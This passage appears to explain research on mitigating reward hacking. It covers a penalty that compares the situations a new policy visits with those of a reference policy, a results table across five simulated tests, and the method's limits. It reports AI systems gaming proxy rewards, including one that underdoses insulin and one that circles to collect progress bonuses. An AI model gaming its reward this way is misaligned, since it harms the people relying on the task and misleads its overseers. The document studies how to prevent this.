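Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual set of situations. If the new policy spends 2% of its time there and otherwise behaves the same way, the square-root term is about 0.06. If it spends 50% of its time there, the term is about 3, so the measured reward would have to rise by about three standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain.

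Developers of language models already penalize a model for straying from an earlier one, but the penalty usually compares individual choices, and small changes in each choice can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system that gave slightly less insulin each time left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the situations resulting from those choices catches this problem.

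The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | Usual penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
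| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every system did worse than its reference policy without a penalty and better than it with the new penalty, though the gains varied widely. In the traffic and diabetes tests, the new penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a system trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic test it closed only 11%. For the language model, the new penalty did only slightly better than the usual one, and the "true" reward was only a larger scoring model.

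These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each test. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate the right strength, although the new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one. The program also has to train a second network to estimate the difference between the policies, because it can't calculate that difference exactly.

The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the penalty outweighs every possible gain, the safest choice is to stay with the reference policy. The guarantee also excludes any action that the reference policy would never take in a given situation, which rules out some good new actions along with bad ones.

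The method also depends on a good reference policy. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes this policy as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward. If the policy already circles to collect progress bonuses, a penalty for departing from it will discourage the system from stopping this behaviour. Designers also build the penalty into a system's training, which they can't do with a trader or an executive.
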